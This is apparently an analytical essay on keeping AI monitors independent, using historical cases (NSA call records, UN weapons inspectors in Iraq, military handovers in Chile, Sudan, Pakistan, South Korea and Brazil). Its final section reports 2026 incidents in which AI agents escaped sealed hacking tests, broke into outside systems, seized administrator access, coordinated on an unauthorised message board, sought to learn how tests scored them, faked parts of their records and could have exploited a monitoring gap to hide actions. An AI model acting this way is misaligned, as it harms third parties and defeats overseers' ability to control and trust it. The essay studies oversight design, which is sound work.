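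The NSA held the database and judged whether its own searches met the standard, which it did badly. In 2009 the surveillance court learned that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard. For several months the NSA then needed the court's approval for each search. The court had approved the programme nearly three years earlier and learned of the violations only when the government reported them. Obama restored court approval in January 2014 and limited searches to two steps, more than a year before the records moved.

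Under the 2015 Act, the government took a starting phone number to the court, and the companies then supplied the records that matched the court's order. The NSA no longer held everyone's records, but it still received more than 151 million in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to a 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers. FCW reported that they came from 11 targets, an average of about 39 million records each. The totals include duplicates and records of calls involving businesses' marketing numbers, which may call thousands of people and greatly extend a search.

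Under the new system, some companies sent the NSA records that it had no right to receive, a failure that could not have happened under the old system. The NSA could not separate these records from the rest, so in June 2018 it announced that it was deleting every record it had collected under the Act since 2015. It tried to fix the errors, but they came back, and it stopped using the programme early in 2019. PCLOB partly blamed the difficulty of using records that companies had created for business purposes. Congress let the legal authority expire in March 2020.

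The programme cost more than $100 million over three years and produced 15 intelligence reports. According to PCLOB, the FBI learned something new from only two of them.

Not all of the poor results can be blamed on the change of custody, because PCLOB traced some of them to changes in technology since the programme began. In 2014 it had also found no case in which the older bulk programme made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Moving the records probably did little harm to security because they were already of little use. The move did keep the NSA from obtaining the call records of people with no connection to a target.

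In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the board that produced these figures, which left the board without enough members to issue a report like the one from 2020.

An AI monitor could copy the arrangement by leaving a developer's logs on the developer's servers and searching them when it had grounds to. This would protect trade secrets and customers' privacy, and spare the monitor from storing huge amounts of data. But the telephone companies had little reason to hide a call because they were not under investigation, whereas an AI developer would be holding evidence about itself. The errors of 2018 went undetected for a long time even though nobody was trying to deceive the NSA, and deliberate deletions by a developer would be much harder to detect. The review group's other option, storing the records with a private third party, fits AI better, provided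 that the logs reach the third party automatically and the developer cannot edit them afterwards.

### How UN inspectors came to depend on spies

A monitor can also lose its independence by borrowing from an intelligence service. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. UNSCOM answered to the Council, and a Swedish diplomat, Rolf Ekéus, led it until 1997. It had few employees of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane with an American pilot.

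UNSCOM needed more help as it learned how much Iraq was hiding. In its early years it supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. In 1995, partly with intelligence from governments, it traced large Iraqi purchases of material for growing bacteria, and Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors came to believe that the security services guarding Saddam Hussein were also moving weapons documents to keep them hidden. To prove it, they wanted to listen to those services' radios, which no UN body knew how to do. From 1996 inspectors took scanners into Iraq, and national intelligence services helped decode the recordings. In 1998 the United States took over much of the eavesdropping.

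A recording of Saddam's guards could show both where documents were going and where Saddam was. UNSCOM wanted the first, while a government that wished to overthrow him wanted both. Because UNSCOM could not decode the recordings itself, it had no way to limit what the intelligence services did with them.

In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. In March the Post added that American agents had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system, without telling UNSCOM, to intercept Iraqi military messages. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its claim that the inspectors were spies, which it had made for years, usually as an excuse to keep them out of a building.

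UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and Iraq had refused to let it back, so the disclosures did not end the inspections. But they made it very hard for UNSCOM's supporters to argue for its return and strengthened the case that Russia, China and France were making for a different body. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

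Inspectors at UNMOVIC were UN employees, and the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Their pay came from a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue, but the UN controlled the account, much as a central pool paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted tips from intelligence services but said that they could not receive inspection findings in return. Under these rules, UNMOVIC gave up some expertise, since many of the best weapons specialists worked for governments that would have lent them.

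A civilian AI office could adopt similar rules for dealing with the NSA. It could accept the NSA's warnings about a model but employ its own testers and refuse to trade a developer's secrets for help. It would also need to understand any test it borrowed, because if it passed data to another agency for analysis, it would be in the same position as UNSCOM with the recordings.

UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and carried out more than 700 inspections. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began to destroy them, but they found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, even at sites that intelligence services had recommended. An American-led search after the war found none either. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, had asked for several more months to finish the work, but the United States and Britain, both permanent members of the UN Security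 Council, which had created UNMOVIC, invaded before he could.

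## Negotiated handovers from military to civilian control

The American armed forces gained custody of nuclear weapons from an agency that could do little except object. Transfers from military to civilian control are harder, because soldiers who hand over control usually keep their weapons, staff and many of their political allies. Civilians may have to offer them something in return, and the soldiers can still break the deal later. An AI developer that accepts outside monitoring is in a similar position, since it keeps its models, engineers and lobbyists.

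Governments in Chile, Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Sudan all tried to bring soldiers or their intelligence services under civilian control. Only Chile and Sudan had a detailed written settlement. In Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea, a civilian government acted by law or decree, and any bargaining was informal.

### What soldiers keep

In *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988), the political scientist Alfred Stepan distinguished military prerogatives from military contestation. Prerogatives are areas that the military believes it has a right to control, whether or not anyone challenges it. Stepan listed eleven, including promotions, cabinet seats and a role in intelligence. Contestation is open conflict with the elected government, for example over budgets or trials for past abuses.

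An army with few prerogatives that rarely contests the government's decisions is under civilian control. In the mid-1980s, Argentina's government took away many of the army's prerogatives and put former rulers on trial, and officers rebelled. Brazil's generals kept most of their prerogatives and seldom protested, because civilians seldom interfered with anything the generals cared about. Stepan called this "unequal civilian accommodation". An army that rarely protests may therefore be obedient, or the government may have stopped asking it for anything. Similarly, a developer that never disputes its monitor's demands may be complying with them, or the monitor may have stopped making any.

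Militaries also challenge civilians for internal reasons. Littlefield and Block examined why Brazil's armed forces openly challenge civilians on some issues and stay silent on others. They argue that threats to military prerogatives explain only part of this pattern.

In *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (1990), the sociologist J. Samuel Valenzuela defined a reserved domain as an area of policy that elected officials want to control but cannot, because someone who doesn't answer to voters threatens, openly or in veiled terms, to bring back authoritarian rule. He distinguished this from tutelary power, a vaguer claim to supervise the government as a whole.

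Valenzuela accepted some limits on elected officials. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, sets monetary policy independently because accountable politicians agreed to let it. By this reasoning, a law that protects an AI testing office from ministers is an acceptable limit, but an exemption that a developer wins by threatening to cut off a product hospitals depend on is closer to a reserved domain.

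Valenzuela also described two transitions, one that puts an elected government in office and a second that makes its authority effective. Concessions that persuade soldiers to accept the first can obstruct the second. In *Toward Consolidated Democracies* (1996), Stepan and Juan Linz therefore do not count a democracy as consolidated while reserved domains tightly constrain its elected government.

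| Country | Terms | What the military kept | Who ran intelligence afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1990 | Elected government under the old regime's constitution, with negotiated changes | Command of the army, guaranteed money, allies in the Senate | The armed forces, joined by a small civilian agency in 2004 | Civilians removed most privileges by 2005 |
| Brazil, 1990 | A new president closed the military-era service by law | Its own intelligence centres and, from 2000, the office above the civilian agency | Civilians, under a general for most of 2000 to 2023 | The agency left the military-led office in 2023 |
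| Pakistan, 2008 | A government order, with no prior agreement | The whole service | A serving general | The government backed down within a day |
| South Korea, 2018 | A government order to replace a military command | Intelligence and investigation in one command | A general under the defence minister | The command joined the 2024 martial law attempt and closed in 2026 |
| Sudan, 2019 | Shared rule for 39 months | Its forces, its companies and the first turn in the chair | A general | The army seized power in October 2021 |

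### How Chile recovered its reserved domains

In October 1988, General Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since 1973, lost a referendum on extending his rule. The opposition accepted his 1980 constitution as the framework for the handover and negotiated some changes to it. Patricio Aylwin won the election that followed and became president in March 1990.

Chile's military kept much of its power after the handover. Pinochet could remain commander of the army for eight years, and he refused when Aylwin asked him to resign. According to Valenzuela, the armed forces received a share of income from copper sales that could never fall below its 1989 level in real terms. Civilians had almost no say over promotions, and officers kept complete control of military intelligence. The army also monitored the government more closely than the government could monitor it, because Pinochet had set up a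 committee of about 50 people to follow every aspect of national policy.

The military's allies in the Senate could protect all of this. The main right-wing list won 16 of the 38 elected seats (42%) with about 33% of the vote. The outgoing regime had already appointed nine more senators, so the right held 25 of the 47 seats and could block changes to the constitution.

Aylwin's government also had almost no intelligence service. Pinochet's secret police closed shortly before he left office, and many of its staff moved to army intelligence. The army twice reminded the government of its strength. In December 1990, while Congress was investigating army payments to his son, Pinochet confined the troops to barracks on alert. In May 1993, commandos in combat dress gathered outside army headquarters in Santiago. The next president, Eduardo Frei, eventually had the state drop the payments case.

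The reserved domains shrank anyway. Pinochet gave up his command on schedule in March 1998. That October the British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge, and he never recovered his influence. Chilean courts had already jailed Manuel Contreras, his first secret police chief, in 1995, after a standoff of several months. They later got around the amnesty for the regime's crimes by treating unsolved disappearances as ongoing kidnappings.

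Chile's right defended the appointed Senate seats until it stopped benefiting from them. The first appointees' terms ended in 1998, and by then centre-left presidents could influence some of the new appointments. Former presidents who had served long enough also became senators for life, including Frei after 2000. The right could no longer count on these seats for a majority. In 2005 it agreed to abolish them, to let the president dismiss the heads of the armed forces, and to make the National Security Council, where officers had held half the seats, an advisory body.

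Civilian control of the Chilean military's money and intelligence took longer. Congress repealed the copper law in 2019, 29 years after the handover, and phased it out gradually. A 2004 law created a civilian National Intelligence Agency but gave it no command over the services' own intelligence branches. In 2016 army intelligence tapped the phone of Mauricio Weibel, a journalist who had exposed officers' theft of copper money. Civilians could by then dismiss the army's commander, but they still could not see much of what his intelligence staff were doing.

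Even so, Chile's handover was a success. No coup followed, and elected governments removed most of the military's political privileges without force. They waited for terms to expire and used each change in the balance of power. Removing the privileges would have been much harder if they had been permanent. A legislature that has to exempt a developer's internal models from a monitoring law could similarly make the exemption expire after three years unless legislators vote to renew it.

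### Sudan's coup before the due date

Sudan's agreement also had an end date, and the army broke the agreement before then. In April 2019, after months of protests, Sudan's generals removed Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for nearly thirty years. In August they signed a constitutional declaration with the civilian opposition. A Sovereignty Council of five officers and six civilians would act as head of state for 39 months. An officer would chair it for the first 21 months and a civilian for the remaining 18. A civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, would run the government until elections.

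The generals chose the ministers of defence and the interior, and the declaration left the armed forces to reform themselves. The army and the Rapid Support Forces, a powerful paramilitary group, also kept their companies. In December 2020 Hamdok complained that about 80% of public revenue was outside the finance ministry's control. The intelligence service had a new name and no longer had the power to arrest people, but a general still ran it.

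A peace agreement with rebel groups in October 2020 restarted Sudan's 39-month transition, and the parties then disagreed about when the military should hand the chair of the Sovereign Council to a civilian. Many civilians expected the handover in November 2021. On 25 October 2021 General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who held the chair, detained Prime Minister Abdalla Hamdok and dissolved the government. In December he restored intelligence officers' power of arrest.

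Sudan's generals had more to lose as the handover approached. A civilian chairman might have pressed for prosecutions over the killing of more than a hundred protesters in June 2019, and a civilian committee was already confiscating property from the old regime's allies. The commitment problem is worst at this point, because the stronger party must act before the handover or face its consequences. After the generals took power in a coup, the United States suspended 700 million dollars in aid and the World Bank stopped its payments, but Burhan stayed in power. The army and the Rapid Support Forces, which had carried out the coup together, went to war with each other in April 2023.

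Pinochet's position in 1998 was much safer than Burhan's. When he gave up command of the army, he became a senator for life, with an amnesty and a friendly bloc in the Senate. Chile had also had an elected Congress since 1990, while Sudan's civilians never managed to set up the legislature the declaration had promised. While they waited for the chairmanship, they controlled few of the things that would have made it useful.

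This is a reason for an AI monitor to obtain working parts of custody early. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, agrees to open its internal models to inspectors in two years. If it hands over nothing before then, it can spend those two years lobbying for repeal and loses nothing by trying. If it sends its logs to an outside archive from the first month, the inspectors can examine those logs even if Larch never opens its models.

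### Pakistan's order of July 2008

The Inter-Services Intelligence directorate (ISI) is Pakistan's most powerful spy agency. It officially answers to the prime minister, but a serving general runs it, and most of its senior staff are officers on loan from the armed forces. In 2008 Pakistan was returning to elected government after more than eight years under General Pervez Musharraf. Foreign governments suspected the ISI of helping the Taliban, and Pakistani politicians accused it of interfering in elections.

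On 26 July 2008 the government of Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani put Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI) under the administrative, financial and operational control of the interior ministry. Gilani was about to meet President George W. Bush in Washington. The army said that nobody had consulted it. Within hours the government said that people had misunderstood the order and that the ISI would continue to answer to the prime minister.

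The army had taken power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, so it did not have to threaten a coup in public. The interior ministry also could not run the ISI, because it lacked the staff and had no authority over the officers' careers. That autumn the army chief's preferred candidate became the ISI's new head. After the terrorist attacks on Mumbai in November, Gilani agreed to send him to India to help the investigation, then withdrew the offer.

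Gilani's party stayed in office until 2013 and led the first elected government in Pakistan to complete its term and hand over to another. Avoiding another fight over the ISI may have helped the government survive, but the ISI remained outside civilian control. In 2021 Prime Minister Imran Khan delayed the appointment of a new ISI chief for about three weeks and then approved the army's choice.

Gilani tried to make the whole transfer in one order, when the elected government was new and the army had lost little of its strength. If a minister moved AI testing overnight to a civilian office with no testers or computing power to do the work, the previous holder could argue just as easily for moving it back.

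### South Korea's counterintelligence command

A transfer can appear to succeed when the old body has only changed its name. South Korea's military counterintelligence service was supposed to catch spies in the armed forces but repeatedly became involved in politics. The armed forces formed it in 1977 by merging the security units of the army, navy and air force. Two years later its commander, Chun Doo-hwan, used it to seize power after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Counterintelligence Command to be dissolved in reform drive*.

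In 2018 investigators found that South Korea's military counterintelligence service had drawn up plans for martial law during the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye a year earlier. President Moon Jae-in closed the service and opened a replacement with about 30% fewer staff. The replacement still gathered intelligence, watched service members and investigated crimes under a single chain of command, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's military counter-intelligence command reform takes shape but concerns remain*. Under the next president, Yoon Suk Yeol, the replacement became the Defense Counterintelligence Command and regained some of the work the service had lost.

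On 3 December 2024 Yoon declared martial law. The command sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission and organised teams to arrest politicians. Choi (2026), in a Korean-language court report for iNews24, describes a memo by the commander, Yeo In-hyung, with plans to arrest 14 prominent people, hold them in detention sites and seize the election commission's servers. *Ex-minister in S Korea jailed for martial law fiasco role* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that martial law lasted about six hours because lawmakers hurried to the Assembly and voted it down.

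Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said in June 2026 that earlier reforms had reshuffled people without changing the structure. On 30 July the new government dissolved the command and divided its work among three bodies. A counterintelligence agency looks for threats, a security support group inspects how well units protect secrets, and the defence ministry's criminal investigators pursue suspects. The command could handle a suspected leak of weapons technology from the first tip to the criminal investigation, but all three bodies may now have to cooperate on such a case. The ministry also planned to cut the workforce from about 3,000 to about 1,500, and it abolished the monitoring of political trends and the gathering of personal information on officers.

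Some continuity with the old organisation remains. In January an advisory committee wanted the government to prioritise a plan for a civilian head, KBS World's Arabic service reported, but the job went to Major-General Pyun Moo-sam, who had been acting commander of the old organisation while it closed. All three bodies answer to the defence minister. The Straits Times quoted a ministry official warning that without checks on the minister, the reform could "disperse functions without fully dispersing control". The government has promised regular reports to the National Assembly and a panel of civilian experts, but it is too early to know whether either will matter.

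In November 2026 Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea faces pressure to close counterintelligence gaps* reported fears that dividing the work could also leave some cases of technology theft with no agency handling them. South Korea had 179 cases of critical technology theft in 2025, including 33 attempts to send the technology abroad. A former intelligence official said that an investigator who inherits a case does not know it as well as the agency that found it. If the public learned of a case missed in this way, a future government would have a reason to restore the old command.

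### When civilians misuse the service

The reforms in South Korea were partly aimed at the wrong people, because the officers who took part in martial law were following an elected president. A Seoul court found in February 2026 that Yoon and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, shared the aim of paralysing the legislature, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026). It sentenced Yoon to life in prison and Kim to 30 years. In September the same court sentenced Yeo to 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Yoon's case was still on appeal at that time.

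South Korea's civilian intelligence agency, the National Intelligence Service, also performed poorly, though one of its leaders acted well. Its deputy director, Hong Jang-won, testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to help round people up and that he had not done so. Its director, Cho Tae-yong, falsely claimed that Yoon had given no orders to arrest politicians. On 18 November 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed Cho's prison term of two and a half years. It ruled that his statement broke the law against political activity by the agency's staff, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court finalizes 2 1/2-year prison term for ex-spy chief* (2026). Both men were civilians, and the law that punished Cho did not depend on who controlled the agency.

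Brazil struggled with the same problem for longer. Its generals created the National Information Service (SNI) after their 1964 coup, and two of its heads later became president. According to Bruneau's *Intelligence Reforms in Brazil* (2007), the general who designed the SNI lamented that he had created a "monster". The military itself began the return to civilian rule and supervised it for eleven years. When a civilian president took office in 1985, an army general still ran the SNI.

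President Fernando Collor closed Brazil's intelligence service, the SNI, in 1990, moved its work to a civilian-led secretariat and dismissed 144 of its officers (FAS, *The Strategic Affairs Secretariat (SAE), 1990-94*). In *Intelligence and Security Services in Brazil*, Cepik (2021) quotes his own earlier verdict that the country's intelligence structures were "emptied but not changed". Congress did not create a successor, the Brazilian Intelligence Agency (ABIN), until December 1999. Within a year, President Fernando Henrique Cardoso had to dismiss its first director after complaints of illegal wiretapping. The director had put a former SNI official accused of torture in charge of one of ABIN's divisions.

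Cardoso also placed ABIN under the Institutional Security Office (GSI), which an army general led. The Senate had to approve ABIN's director but not the general above him. In 2005, according to The Brazilian Report, ABIN agents accused the general then heading the GSI of withholding their findings about corruption in the postal service from President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. President Dilma Rousseff moved the agency to a civilian office in 2015, and her successor moved it back in 2016.

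Brazil's Congress had weak control over intelligence for years. Its intelligence oversight committee had one staff member in December 2006, six years after Congress created it. Bruneau still judged the reforms highly successful for democracy. Brazil now had several competing services instead of one, a clear legal framework and far more openness than before. He worried mainly that the new system wasn't very good at intelligence.

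The scandal that Brazilians call the "parallel ABIN" came later, under President Jair Bolsonaro. The Federal Police allege that a group inside the agency used FirstMile, a program that locates mobile phones, to follow judges, politicians and journalists without court permission. Alexandre Ramagem, ABIN's director at the time and a police officer close to the Bolsonaro family, is among those accused of organising it. He was a civilian, but the agency was still under the GSI and its general, and this military supervision did not prevent the alleged spying.

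A week after Lula returned to office in January 2023, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court, and the new government blamed the GSI for failing to stop them. A presidential decree of 1 March 2023 put ABIN under Lula's civilian chief of staff. Lula chose Luiz Fernando Corrêa, a former head of the Federal Police, to lead the agency, as The Brazilian Report's *Lula nominates new head of intelligence agency* noted. In June 2025 the police accused more than thirty people in the "parallel ABIN" case, including Corrêa, whom they accused of obstructing the investigation.

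ABIN is now under civilian control, but its history gives little reason to think that this alone will keep it out of politics. Marcelo Pimentel, a reserve colonel who specialised in intelligence, told Congresso em Foco that the 2023 transfer only began the agency's demilitarisation. The police investigation is better evidence of progress, because another agency was able to investigate ABIN under both its old and new leaders, which nobody could have done to the SNI.

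### Evidence from larger samples

Five countries are too few to show how often handovers fail. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo looked at roughly 120 transitions to democracy since 1800. About two-thirds of the new democracies, like Chile, began with a constitution inherited from the outgoing regime. Albertus and Menaldo found that these constitutions tended to protect the old rulers from punishment and their allies from redistribution. Later governments sometimes replaced or amended them, usually after the old leaders had died or lost influence, as happened in Chile.

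In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015), Milan Svolik separated democracies that ended in a coup from those where an elected leader took too much power. He found that the risk of a coup drops sharply and stays low once a democracy has survived long enough, but he found no similar drop in the risk from elected leaders. This fits South Korea, where the army had stayed out of power for more than three decades before an elected president ordered troops into the legislature. A civilian AI monitor might likewise outlast the developers' early resistance but remain just as exposed to a president who wants to misuse it.

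Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. That success rate is probably far higher than an officer chosen at random would have had, because most people who expect to fail never try.

Negotiated handovers have the same selection problem. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz collected data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and about half of the regime changes they recorded only replaced one autocracy with another. The armies that negotiated with civilians differed from the rest before talks began. Some were too weak to stay in power, and others were strong enough to set the terms of their departure.

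Comparing coup rates after negotiated and unnegotiated exits can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40 armies negotiate terms before leaving power and 40 leave without any. Strong armies later stage a coup in 30% of cases and weak ones in 10%, whether or not they negotiated. If 30 of the armies that negotiated are strong and 10 are weak, 10 of those 40 will stage a coup. If 10 of the armies that left without terms are strong and 30 are weak, 6 of those 40 will. Negotiation seems to raise the risk of a coup from 15% to 25%, although it has no effect in this example.

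The bias can also make negotiated handovers look safer than they are, if generals negotiate only when they expect to live comfortably under civilian rule. Following one country over time avoids part of this problem because it compares an army with itself. Chile's record from 1990 to 2005 is therefore more informative than a comparison between Chile and Sudan, though a growing economy and Pinochet's arrest also helped the Chilean civilians.

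Voluntary AI monitoring also has a selection problem. The first developers to agree to it may be those with the least to hide or those that expect to write the terms. Their good behavior would be weak evidence of how a company that refused would behave. A law that applied to every developer above a certain size would solve this problem, but it would also cover the companies with the strongest reasons to resist.

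## Monitoring run by AI companies and the evaluators they choose

Most monitoring of frontier models has always taken place inside the companies that train them. A developer's staff test each model, and software monitors the company's AI agents as they work. When the software raises an alert, an employee on call decides how to respond. Outside evaluators examine parts of this work by agreement with the developer. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that attracted little attention until the summer of 2026.

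### What outside evaluators get

METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do without help and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests for scheming, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. Irregular, a security firm called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests models' hacking skill. OpenAI gave all three organizations early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

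Early access does not guarantee enough time for testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint that it had relatively little time to test o3. METR's results may therefore have been less complete than those for an earlier model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms for outside evaluators. Some evaluators test a model with its safeguards reduced. Some can also read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering or acting, which may show that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company says it does this to protect confidential information and correct factual errors.

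The contract excerpts that OpenAI published give it more control than that explanation suggests. The confidentiality rules cover everything an unreleased model produces, anything the evaluator discovers by using it, and the terms of the contract. An evaluator who found a dangerous skill a week before release would need OpenAI's written permission to tell the public.

OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, either in money or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result, but some evaluators decline. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments but accepts free access and computing credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The developer still chooses its evaluator, as the plants in Gujarat did, and need not invite the same one back.

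METR was also able to assess several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, without the companies' involvement because anyone can download those models. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do the same with models that those companies keep on their own servers.

Early in 2026, METR tried examining whole companies instead of single models. Each participating company gave METR its most capable internal model and a wide range of private information, including how it used and monitored AI internally. This gave METR a much better view of internal use. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

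Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a test just before release can miss serious risks. A model in internal use could start working against its developer long before release. The risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses the model. And a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

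### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of several models in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and connected it to the break-in a day later. It made the connection almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as the software developer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

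OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. Its report describes these:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
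| 5 July | After a software service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Staff detected suspicious activity on the internal network | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and began containment on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more important. The security tool gave OpenAI two weeks' notice that agents in its hacking tests were misbehaving, and the July investigation found strong evidence of it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents talking to each other. OpenAI acknowledges that, with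 hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

As in Feaver's model, detection was not enough. OpenAI already had the access, records and staff it needed, and complete authority to stop its own tests. Better alerts might have made little difference on 27 June, because the people who responded to the alerts thought the tests could continue. OpenAI's report mentions no outside evaluator who saw the alerts or had a say in that decision.

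OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI was monitoring its customers' agents more closely than those in its own research environment, where it ran a more persistent model with fewer restrictions.

### What METR and Redwood could check

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents' main goal seemed to be to find out how the test would score them.

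OpenAI was generous in some respects. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the message board, and let them speak with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The investigators had planned only one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps they had noted in their drafts. The additional data led them to expand and revise their findings significantly.

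OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. Before the third and last visit, it supplied a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them and concluded that the transcripts they had covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. They could make this check only because OpenAI had agreed to the third visit.

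Even then, the investigators could not read everything. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Using it, they found that agents had faked parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, but they later noticed cases it had missed.

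They could not question the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any way that matters, but it cannot rule this out.

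The agreement also limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators could examine what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. They could not examine how training had produced this behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would help. They also could not examine the message boards that agents had used during training in May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

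METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task. The public therefore has no account of the company's actions comparable to the independent account of what the agents did. The account of the missed warnings in May, June and July comes from OpenAI. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and says they helped validate its key findings.

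OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote the agents' raw reasoning thirty times, although their private version quoted it more than a hundred times. The investigators say that, apart from the cases they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They also admit that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their choices about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the prospect of future access can influence even evaluators who refuse payment, much as favours do in Tirole's model.

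METR has said that a fuller investigation would need to look for the training runs that encouraged the behaviour and test whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

A separate review was better suited to finding faults in OpenAI's monitoring. From 21 July, the day after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, until 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system that OpenAI uses to watch its agents. They could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions.

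This is good evidence that outsiders can find things a capable company has overlooked. But while OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received only a broad summary, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose any removals. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

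### When the hired evaluator makes the mistake

Outside evaluators can also cause incidents. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from hacking tests that should have been sealed off, then entered other organisations' real systems. Anthropic disclosed this at the end of July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency, the models had breached three organisations, and the misconfigured tests went back to April.

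The tests involved Irregular, so they count against hired evaluators as well as developers. Separation protects a monitor from pressure but does not make it careful. A firm that tests hacking skill has to run capable models with reduced safeguards, and a wrong network setting can turn an exercise into a real attack. Someone should also check the evaluator's test environment. In Gujarat, a second team repeated a random share of the auditors' measurements, but for a hacking test the second team would have to confirm that the environment is closed before anyone starts the model.

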